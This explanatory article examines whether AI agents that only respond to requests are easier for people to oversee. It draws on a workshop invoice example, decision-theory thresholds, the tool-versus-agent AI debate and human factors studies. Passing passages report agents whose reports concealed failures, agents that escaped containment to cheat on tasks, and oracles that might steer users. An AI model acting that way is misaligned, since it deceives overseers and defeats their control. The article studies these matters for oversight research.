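# Does restricting AI agents to responding, rather than initiating, improve human oversight?

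## What it means for an agent to respond or to initiate

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, editing files or making payments. Some agents work only when a person asks them to. Others start on a timer, or when an email arrives, and look for work that nobody has requested. Computer scientists have argued since the 1990s over how much software should do unasked. They have debated whether people can better control software that waits for requests, and how much useful work goes undone while it waits.

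When someone types a question into a chatbot, the language model behind it writes a reply, and nothing more happens until the person types again. The reply changes things in the world only if a person reads it and acts on it. An agent also has tools, which are other programs that the model can call to do things such as search an inbox, edit a file or transfer money. The model writes a call, the tool carries it out and returns a result, and the model reads the result before writing the next call. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or something interrupts it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the same distinction between a basic chatbot, which gives one output per query, and an agent, which works through many steps without a person directing each one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues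 30 prominent products, and includes only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and could change things on a computer as well as converse.

An agent's trigger is whatever starts it working, which can be a person's message, a timer, or an outside event such as an incoming email. A run is the agent's work from the trigger until it stops. A standing instruction is one that a person gives once and that authorises many later runs, such as "every Monday, file the weekend's receipts". A response-only agent starts work only when a person asks, and stops when it has finished that request. An agent takes initiative when it starts a message, a task or an action that nobody asked for at that moment.

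The words "at that moment" matter because a person who set up the Monday job in March did ask for it, in a sense, but is probably thinking about something else when it runs in October. Some theorists draw the line elsewhere. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) classes work triggered by a schedule or an event as reactive, along with work done on request, because the activation comes from outside. He reserves "proactive" for an agent that weighs what it observes against its standing commitments and decides whether to act. This is a reasonable way to sort kinds of agency, but it is less helpful for studying oversight because it puts an unattended nightly job in the same class as a question somebody has just typed.

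### What an overseer has to be able to do

In an invented example, the owner of a joinery workshop with six employees has given an AI assistant access to the firm's email, calendar and payments. The inbox contains an unpaid invoice for €1,840 from a timber supplier. Human oversight here means the owner's ability to notice the assistant's actions, judge them, stop them in time and undo them. She can easily have some of these abilities without the others. She may see a payment go out but be unable to tell that the invoice was forged, or she may spot the forgery a minute after the money has left. She may also shut the assistant down and still be unable to get the money back.

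Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. They say that intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the causal control to do something about it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having an approval button is not enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly criticizes the phrase "human in the loop" because it can describe a person who sets a goal, approves a plan, confirms a transaction, watches a run or investigates afterwards. Each of these people sees different information. An owner who approves the plan "pay this week's suppliers" cannot catch a wrong account number in one of the payment calls.

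Whether people can stop an agent or undo what it did depends on the product and the action. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products in their index. Four run autonomously but had no documented stop option, and some business platforms only allow users to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill-switches and rollbacks may fail because some agents act faster than people can follow or take steps that nobody can reverse.

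European law asks for roughly the same abilities. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the part of the EU's AI Act on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
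- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Monitoring corresponds to noticing, and the items on automation bias and interpretation concern judging. The other two abilities match less closely. The article requires a halt "in a safe state" but doesn't mention speed, and reversing an output is easier than undoing its effects. A bank clerk can overrule a machine's credit recommendation before anyone acts on it, but an agent's output may be the bank transfer itself. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for confirmation before any high-impact step and an undo function where technically feasible.

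*Article 14* does not distinguish between agents that wait for a request and agents that start work themselves, although it requires oversight to match a system's "level of autonomy". It will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. An assistant that pays a workshop's bills would not normally count as high-risk.

### Five grades of initiative

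Between an agent that only answers and one that runs its own agenda lie several intermediate designs. The timber invoice goes differently under each.

1. **The agent works only when asked.** The invoice stays in the inbox until the owner types "do we owe anyone money?" or "pay the timber people". If she forgets, it goes overdue.
2. **The agent may contact the person unprompted, but may not act.** Last week, on an errand that the owner had requested, the assistant came across the invoice. On Wednesday it sends her a message: €1,840 to the timber supplier falls due on Friday. It has not gone back into the accounts to see whether she has paid already, so this may be a false alarm.
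3. **The agent may also read and prepare unprompted, but change nothing.** Overnight the assistant goes through the inbox, matches the invoice to the order and the bank statement, confirms that no payment has gone out, and drafts a transfer that it has no permission to submit. In the morning the owner presses the button, or doesn't.
4. **The agent may act unprompted within a standing instruction.** In January the owner wrote: pay known suppliers two days before the due date, up to €2,000 an invoice. The assistant pays on Wednesday, and she finds out when she next reads the log.
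5. **The agent may choose its own tasks.** The owner has never mentioned invoices. She asked the assistant, in general terms, to keep the firm's finances healthy. It pays the supplier, calculates that cash will be short in March, writes to three customers about their overdue bills and cancels a software subscription.

Only a grade 1 agent is response-only. Proactive assistants offer or give help without being asked, and many go no further than contacting or preparing. Always-on agents fall in the upper grades. They keep memory between runs and start running on timers and events as well as on messages.

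The owner's position changes most between grades 3 and 4. While the assistant only prepares payments, none goes out unless she acts, so she can stop a bad one by doing nothing. Once it pays under a standing instruction, she has to have foreseen the problem when she wrote the terms, be watching at the right moment, or get the money back afterwards. The boundary between grades 4 and 5 is much less sharp, since "keep the finances healthy" is also a standing instruction, but one whose wording leaves far more open. Dias Ferreira proposes a formal test of whether someone holds a mandate over the agent, meaning an authorisation that sets out what it may do on that person's behalf and that the person can revoke. This test does not separate grades 4 and 5, because the owner could hold such a mandate in both.

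Other scales divide the range differently. *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses four steps (none, notification, suggestion, intervention), ordered by how much they intrude on the user. At the last step, the assistant picks an option itself. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, distinguish preparing material without presenting it, suggesting it for review, and executing without further confirmation. Their scale puts silent preparation below making a suggestion, whereas the five grades put it above. Both orders make sense because they rank different things. Silent drafting is the milder step if the concern is distraction, since it interrupts nobody. But it can be the larger step for oversight, since an assistant that reads through a firm's mail at night does more out of its owner's sight than one that sends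 her a reminder.

### Who starts a run, and who decides what happens in it

The grades describe what an agent may do unprompted, but not how much it decides for itself during a run, and the two vary independently. Suppose the owner asks an agent to "go through the last five years of accounts and fix whatever is wrong." An agent that does this and then stops is response-only in the strict sense, but it could take thousands of steps with nobody watching and alter hundreds of records based on its own reading of "wrong". By contrast, a script-like agent that starts itself at eight each morning, counts the unpaid invoices and writes the number in a spreadsheet decides almost nothing, even though it initiates every run.

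Products on the market cover most of the range between responding and initiating. Staufer and colleagues describe ordinary chat in Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as turn-based, with the agent carrying out a single set of actions and then waiting for the next prompt. Two browser agents in their index, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, also start from a prompt, but the user cannot easily intervene or steer until the task is finished. Several business platforms run agents that are triggered by a new email or a database change and work with no person involved during the task. The index grades autonomy by the user's role, from directing the work to only observing it. This scale measures how much freedom an agent has during a run, so a browser agent that starts from a prompt can still rank near the top.

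Research terms tend to blur this distinction. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) defined an agent as having autonomy, social ability, reactivity and "pro-activeness", meaning goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative". An agent can meet that last condition entirely within a run that somebody requested. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) note in *(Computer) Vision in Action* that the term proactivity is currently used for both opening an interaction and taking initiative during one. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) calls the concept "loosely defined" and inconsistently applied. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) more carefully separates choosing when to act from choosing how much to do.

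One common way to limit what an agent does during a run is the approval prompt, a request that a person allow a particular action before the agent takes it. Designers can add approval prompts to any run, whatever triggered it, but in practice the use of prompts often varies with the type of trigger. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, according to Staufer and colleagues, actions need approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers can work in the background without it. This complicates any comparison between agents that wait for a request and agents that don't. If people catch more errors with agents that wait, the reason may be that those agents had shorter runs or more frequent approval prompts. More prompts don't reliably improve oversight, however. Mitchell and colleagues report that users who face a stream of prompts stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

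The target of an agent's initiative also matters. It can be the overseer, as when the agent asks, warns or reports, or the outside world, as when it sends, pays or deletes. Suppose the owner has asked the assistant to pay the timber invoice, and the bank details on it differ from last month's. Pausing to tell her is initiative, since she never requested a fraud check, and it makes her more likely to notice something she would want to know. A rule against all initiative would forbid unprompted warnings like this one as well as unprompted payments, although only the payments take a decision out of the owner's hands.

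Initiative towards the overseer also has drawbacks. Oh and colleagues list irrelevant suggestions and badly timed interruptions among the ways proactive work can burden a user more than it helps. Reports may also be wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues cite cases of agents whose reports concealed failures. An owner who is wrongly told that all the bills have gone out is worse off than one who hears nothing and checks. Designers also cannot always separate initiative towards the overseer from initiative towards others by restricting tools, because a warning to the owner and a demand to a customer may be sent from the same email account.

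### Direct control against delegation

The classic version of this dispute dates from 1997, when Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) prints excerpts. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see the result at once. He argued that users who can predict what a system will do are willing to take responsibility for what they do with it, and that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines that responsibility. In a 1994 article that the Elon/Pew Predictions Database quotes, Maes objected that under direct manipulation nothing starts unless the user starts it, and the user has to monitor everything that happens. She thought untrained people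 facing a constantly changing network, with more to track than they could manage, would have to delegate to software that knew their interests and kept running while they did other things. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, already sold second-hand CDs under what amounted to a standing instruction to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months.

Maes and Shneiderman ended their debate closer together than they began. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software behind the interface as long as the interface itself stayed predictable, and he urged agent developers to let people monitor and supervise their agents. Eric Horvitz later called the opposition between agents and direct manipulation a "false dichotomy" (recounted in Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, *Having Lunch Now*, 2026)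 and argued for mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the machine may take the next step.

Some of that agreement depended on low stakes. When a questioner raised cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she had kept to applications where an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. An assistant that can empty a firm's bank account could do much more harm. Both speakers also used control and the sense of control interchangeably; Maes wanted an interface in which the user "feels in control or has control". An owner can feel fully in control of an assistant even if she has no way to stop its next payment, and an experiment that measures only how she feels would not detect the problem.

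## Theoretical arguments for and against making agents wait

Shneiderman and Maes argued over how software should behave in general. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave software a rule for deciding case by case whether to act, ask or do nothing. One can use that rule to estimate roughly how much benefit is lost by making an agent wait. But the rule leaves out some of the reasons people want agents to wait, which have more to do with keeping control than with average benefit. AI safety researchers have taken those reasons further and proposed systems that only answer questions.

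### When to act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, tried out his rule in LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email and calendar software. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Horvitz had trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing unless the user clicked its icon. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked whether the user wanted an appointment. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in the form with its best guess. The user then corrected and saved the entry, so the most LookOut did on its own was preparation, or grade 3 on the scale of initiative.

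The choice among the three options depends on expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, and an option's expected utility is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

expected utility of acting = p × (utility of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when unwanted)

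Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same shape. On a graph against p, each option is a straight line, and the best option at any p is whichever line is highest there. Setting two of the formulas equal gives the threshold at which their lines cross. For a bolder option and a more cautious one, it works out as:

p* = loss if unwanted ÷ (loss if unwanted + gain if wanted)

The loss and the gain here are how much worse or better the bolder option does than the cautious one.

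The joinery workshop's €1,840 timber invoice is due in two days, and the owner hasn't mentioned it. Paying late would annoy the supplier, paying a bill that is forged or already settled would be much worse, and asking the owner would take a little of their attention. The utilities below are invented.

| The assistant's choice | Owner wants the payment | Owner does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | 10 | −30 |
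| Ask first | 8 | −2 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

Paying has an expected utility of 40p − 30, asking has 10p − 2, and doing nothing has −5p. The assistant should therefore do nothing when p is below 2/15 (about 0.13), ask when p is between 2/15 and 28/30 (about 0.93), and pay without asking only when p is higher.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while missed help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. The size of the possible mistake matters at least as much. If a wrong payment did 300 units of harm instead of 30, the assistant would need to be 99.3% sure before paying unasked. If the bank could recall the money, so that a wrong payment did only 4 units of harm, 50% would be enough. A reliable undo function can therefore justify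 more initiative than a much better guess about what the owner wants.

Suppose the assistant has matched the invoice to the order and the bank statement, and puts p at 0.97. Paying is then worth 8.8 units, asking 7.7 and doing nothing −4.85. If a rule forbids unprompted payment but lets the assistant ask, the owner loses 1.1 units. If the rule also forbids asking, which makes the assistant response-only, she loses 13.65. Nearly all of the loss in this example comes from preventing the assistant from asking.

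Banning unprompted payments may even leave the owner better off, because the 0.97 is the assistant's own estimate and may be too high. If the owner wants only 80% of the payments to which the assistant assigns 97%, paying without asking is worth 2 units on average and asking is worth 6. Asking becomes the better policy once the estimate is four percentage points too high. LookOut also inferred p from the text of an email, which the sender writes. This hardly mattered when the worst result was an unwanted calendar window, but a good forgery of the timber supplier's invoice would raise p.

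This analysis assumes that the owner reads the question and answers it correctly. Suppose she approves every payment she wants but catches only 13.6% of the ones she doesn't, the rate found in research on how well people check agents that wait for approval. An unwanted payment does the same damage whether she approves it or the assistant makes it unprompted, so the utility of asking when she doesn't want the payment falls from −2 to 0.136 × (−2) + 0.864 × (−30), or about −26.2. Asking is then never the best choice, and the assistant should do nothing below p = 0.67 and pay above it. At p = 0.5, asking yields −9.1 units and doing nothing yields −2.5, so this owner would be better off with an assistant that never proposed anything.

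This extension is an illustration, not one of Horvitz's results. The word "never" also depends on the invented numbers, because asking becomes worthwhile again over a narrow range once the owner catches more than one bad proposal in seven. If she catches half, asking is best from about 0.55 to 0.88. The general pattern depends less on those numbers. The worse a person is at checking, the narrower the range in which asking helps, and the less protection she gets from a rule that an agent must always ask first.

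Horvitz's rule also treats each decision separately. It gives a question the same 2-unit penalty whether it is the first of the morning or the fortieth, although the fortieth probably gets less thought. To save users time and limit the nuisance, LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages, which took longer to read, and withdrew if the user didn't answer its question. But Horvitz's paper did not test whether users noticed LookOut's mistakes, and there was little reason to test this for appointments.

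### Four reasons to make agents wait

Someone might accept the arithmetic and still want agents to wait, because an agent can benefit its owner on average without her being able to control what it does. The case for response-only agents rests on four premises: a person is present when work starts, human requests limit the pace of action, a stated request gives a standard for judging the result, and an idle agent cannot pursue aims of its own. These premises concern people's ability to notice, stop and judge an agent's actions. They don't help people undo those actions, since a bank transfer, for example, is just as hard to reverse when somebody asked for it.

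The most intuitive argument for making agents wait is that someone is present when a run begins. Whoever types a request knows that the run is starting and what it is for, whereas an agent that starts itself at three in the morning does so with nobody watching. But a request guarantees only that somebody was there at the beginning. A business owner can ask an agent to clean up five years of accounts and then go home. The person who makes the request may also not be the one responsible for the result. If an apprentice tells the agent to order oak, the owner is no more likely to notice than if a timer had started the run. She might well pay more attention to a scheduled job that begins at nine with a notice on her screen. The argument therefore supports telling overseers when runs begin, and making agents wait for a request is only one way to do that.

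Making an agent wait for requests limits its pace, which would help an overseer stop things in time. People can type only so many requests in a day, so a response-only agent can't start a thousand runs overnight or get caught in a loop with another machine's automatic replies. But this limits only the number of runs, not the number of actions in each run. If an agent gets twenty requests in a day and each leads to 500 tool calls, it takes 10,000 actions, and reviewing them at ten seconds each would take its owner nearly 28 hours. The limit also disappears once somebody writes a script to send the requests. A cap on payments per hour would slow the agent more directly, whatever triggered it.

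The argument about standards is stronger, at least for specific requests. If the owner asks the assistant to pay the timber supplier €1,840, she can compare the payment with her request. If the assistant pays somebody unprompted, she first has to work out what it was trying to do. Many requests are much vaguer, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misspecification, in which a goal has several readings and an AI system pursues one that people did not intend. The paper compares the problem to drafting a law without loopholes, and argues that a more capable system can do more damage with a small ambiguity. "Fix whatever is wrong with the accounts" gives the owner almost nothing to check the result against. The standing instruction on supplier payments gives her much more, although it lets the assistant start work unasked.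 She can judge the result more easily if the instruction was precise, and recent instructions are not always precise.

One argument for making agents wait is that a response-only agent that might work against its users can't plan between requests, because it isn't running. Bengio and colleagues give this some support by arguing that an agent needs a persistent state to keep track of a goal it is pursuing. An agent can still pursue an unwanted goal during a run that somebody requested, however. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) attributes such goals to training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and trial-and-error training then rewards them for reaching outcomes. Afterwards they keep behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Bengio cites agents that broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks people had assigned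 them, so working on a request did not keep them within its limits.

An agent that waits for requests may still influence what happens after a run ends. If it can save files, it can leave notes for its next run, and if it has access to a scheduler, it can arrange for another program to start later. Making agents wait still has some value because it gives a badly trained agent fewer chances to cause trouble. But to stop the agent from carrying plans from one run to the next, a designer would also have to restrict its memory and what it can leave behind.

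### Systems that only answer

The AI safety debate has mostly concerned systems that give advice but do not act on it, which is a stricter restriction than waiting for a request. If an owner asked such a system about an invoice, it would tell her whom to pay and how much, and she would make the payment herself. A response-only agent would make the payment once she told it to. The arguments that advice-only systems are safe therefore apply only partly to response-only agents, although several of the arguments against such systems apply fully.

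Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started one round of this debate with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute, a research group that worried about advanced AI, for overlooking the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore (reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*). In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results and the alternatives. He argued that as long as programmers can separate the two steps, they can turn an agent into a tool or a tool into an agent.

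Karnofsky thought a very capable AI would be "far more safe" as a tool. It would not be instructed to bring anything about through what it displays, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary error. Critics objected that a tool would need to gather data, and that gathering data is a way of acting. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed those steps to be reliable. Removing reviews in this way might gradually turn a tool into an agent.

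About a month later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that "show the user a plan" sounds harmless only because it is in English. To build the system, somebody has to define mathematically what counts as a good explanation. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks a system designed to make accurate predictions for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. A system designed instead to produce outcomes the patient would like may say something false because believing it would lead the patient to a better result. Both systems influence events through what they tell people, without taking any action themselves.

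His argument about checking matters more for everyday oversight. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true explanation is a search through billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. A person still has to carry out the plan, but does so on trust. In Horvitz's terms, the system asks before every action and the person catches no errors, so asking adds delay without protection. The same problem would arise if a response-only agent asked its owner to approve a reconciliation she couldn't follow.

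In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't mean to deny completely that the two designs differed in safety. He also wrote that he had thought about what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion, but had not got far in stating it precisely. Karnofsky assumed that human review would catch bad plans, and Yudkowsky gave examples in which it couldn't, but neither had measurements.

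A related proposal is the "oracle", an AI that people confine and allow only to answer questions. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses it at greater length, and Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) summarises the main points of that discussion. Oracles are comparatively easy to confine, and some of their answers are easy to check, such as solutions to certain hard mathematical problems. But an oracle that aims to answer well might steer its users towards easy questions, or use its answers to make the world more predictable. Its understanding of what it means to stay confined might also shift as it learns more. Even a perfectly safe oracle would give its owner great power, which the owner could misuse. Most of these worries assume a system much more capable than an assistant that pays bills, but people could misuse a less capable system too. Requiring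 a human request offers no defence against misuse, because the person misusing the system is the one making the request.

Branwen argues that people will turn AI tools into agents. The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If human review takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. The faster the machine becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Branwen also describes "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of computers. The humans at first chose most of the moves, then picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including misclicks.

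A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think will often learn more from the same resources than one that only processes what it is given. Branwen adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. As Branwen acknowledges, this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. The claim is also about performance, and a more capable agent can still be harder to supervise. The owner of a small workshop might sensibly give up some performance to keep a veto over payments.

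A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described the same drift on a small scale. He would write a program to answer a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible, often as a permanent background process. He had learned from long experience and many errors how to keep such programs from making a mess, but they still surprised him. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about software in general. He noted that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, because getting human advice on such matters is more trouble than it is worth.

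Events since then have partly supported both sides. Large language models acquired broad abilities largely by learning to predict text, which is closer to Karnofsky's expectation than to the view that a capable AI must be an agent from the start. Companies then trained them further, connected them to tools and sold them as agents, much as Branwen had predicted. These developments don't show whether people oversee AI better when it waits for requests. But they suggest that developers will face commercial pressure to drop a restriction to answering, or to acting on request, unless something other than their own restraint keeps it in place.

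The most developed recent version of the idea is the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors. In their 2025 paper, they divide agency into three components: intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which is a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the loss-of-control risks that concern them. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but no goals and very limited means of acting. One of its two parts would generate theories that might explain the available data. The other would estimate the probability of a given answer to a question by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to those with better support.

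Several features of the design address the old objections to oracles. Each question should have only one correct probability, which leaves the system no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. The system keeps no memory between queries, so the same question gets the same answer. Training also ignores what happens in the world after an answer is given. A prediction can still influence events, as when a published election forecast changes how people vote, and several different forecasts might each prove self-fulfilling. The proposed remedy is to ask instead what would happen if someone deleted the answer before anyone read it.

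Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm despite a safety filter. Roughly, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that predictors like that are rare and that nothing in the training favours them. The proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also depends on separating facts about the world from things people have merely said, and the paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm. Bengio's organisation LawZero is trying to build a predictor of the kind the paper describes.

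The 2025 paper explains that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, having another program carry out each answer, and including the results in the next question. The predictor would still only respond to queries, but the surrounding program would initiate the actions. A response-only agent has the same weakness if its requests come from software.

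### Warnings that nobody requested

A system that never volunteers information can't warn people about problems they haven't asked about. The debate over tools and oracles often obscures this because its examples begin with someone who already knows what to ask. The workshop owner has no reason to ask about changed bank details until she knows that they have changed. Even a direct question may not reveal the problem. Branwen cites Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written on oracles, for the point that a system's summary of a plan may leave out the drawback people would care about most.

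Under Horvitz's method, a warning can be justified even when the problem is unlikely. Suppose a warning takes 2 units of the owner's attention whether or not she needs it, and always prevents the loss of 30 units from a forged invoice. The assistant should then warn her whenever the chance of forgery is above 2/30, or about 7%. But for invoices right at that threshold, 14 out of 15 warnings are false alarms. An owner who has dismissed fourteen of them may not read the fifteenth, and the calculation leaves out that risk. It strongly supports allowing some warnings, but gives little support for allowing every warning that passes the test when considered alone.

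In its manual mode, LookOut acted only when the user clicked, but the user could have it show a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. Hovering over the icon showed a summary of the action it would have taken. The check mark doesn't interrupt the user or change the calendar, but the program has to analyse each message without a request. It also helps only people who look at it, so it would be a weak defence against a forged invoice that is due today.

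Scientist AI is also meant to give warnings, despite having no goals. Bengio and colleagues propose using it as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. The guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one of them, and flags or blocks the action if that probability is too high. Such a guardrail would check every payment the workshop's assistant proposed, even at night, and the owner would not have to suspect a problem first. She would be relying on a system that is non-agentic in Bengio and colleagues' sense but starts work without a human request, so a strict rule that AI may run only when a person asks would forbid the guardrail.

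*AI Safety* (2026) treats such a predictor as one component among several, alongside independent verification and operational controls over the whole system. The predictor's designers also caution that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and that whether the guardrail would hold against a powerful agent that hides its goals remains an open question.

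## Earlier experiments on automation and interruption

Under Horvitz's rule, asking is worthwhile only if people read the question and judge it well. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began testing this long before language models, with pilots and with students acting as operators. Their experiments often varied who makes the final decision, who changes how much the machine does, or who chooses when an interruption happens. They seldom compared a machine that waits for a request with one that starts by itself.

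### From consent to veto

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the version that later researchers usually cite. In paraphrase:

1. The computer offers no help.
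2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always reports.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

If the person does nothing, the machine waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Human factors researchers call level 5 management by consent, and they use the term management by exception for arrangements in which the machine acts unless somebody objects. The workshop assistant that drafts a transfer and waits for the owner's click works by consent. It would work by exception if it announced the payment and sent it half an hour later unless she objected.

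Suppose, as an invented example, that the owner recognises four out of five bad payments she looks at. Under consent, she eventually looks at every payment, so 20% of the bad ones go out. Under a half-hour veto, if she looks in time only half the time, she stops 40% of the bad payments (0.5 × 0.8) and 60% go out. But every good payment leaves on time, whereas under consent half of them wait longer than half an hour. If she always looked in time, both arrangements would let through 20% of the bad payments. Consent therefore stops bad payments from going out before she has looked at them, but doesn't stop the ones she looks at and fails to recognise.

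Like the autonomy grades in the index by Staufer and colleagues, the scale leaves out who started the exchange.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also replaced the single scale with four, one for each stage of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The workshop's assistant might collect and match invoices without help and recommend which ones to pay, but have no power to pay them. Researchers who later applied this model to military drones recommended a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but only a moderate level for decisions unless the automation was perfectly reliable.

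### What pilots missed when they had to approve

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent works with trained people. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automated systems implemented a sound clearance incorrectly. The pilots could refuse or intervene, and the researchers recorded whether they noticed that they should.

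The pilots often missed conflicts, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do next.

This is direct evidence about judging. The pilots were qualified and nothing went ahead without their consent, yet they approved actions they would have refused had they understood them. The finding about unexpected extras matters most for agents. A workshop owner who approves "pay the timber supplier" is probably checking the name and the amount. If the assistant also replaces the supplier's stored bank details in the same step, she has no particular reason to look for that change. A prompt that lists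 every effect of an action would help more than one that repeats the request, although Olson and Sarter did not test such prompts.

Keeping the final decision can still help people stay alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the release decision than under full automation. The paper recommends leaving the decision with them on performance grounds alone. This result is consistent with Olson and Sarter's, which concerns judging rather than noticing, because a person who has to approve each action may watch more attentively and still approve the wrong ones.

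Checking also takes time that automation was meant to save. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews US Air Force experiments in which one person supervised several simulated drones. In the first experiment, participants took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they spent time verifying an aid they knew was imperfect.

### Losing track of what the machine is doing

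People who stop doing a task themselves tend to know less about it. Human factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Endsley and Kiris studied it in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice from coded rules. When the expert system failed, people with poor awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from working out the problem to watching a machine do it.

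A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two rankings agree.

| As automation increased | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
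| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

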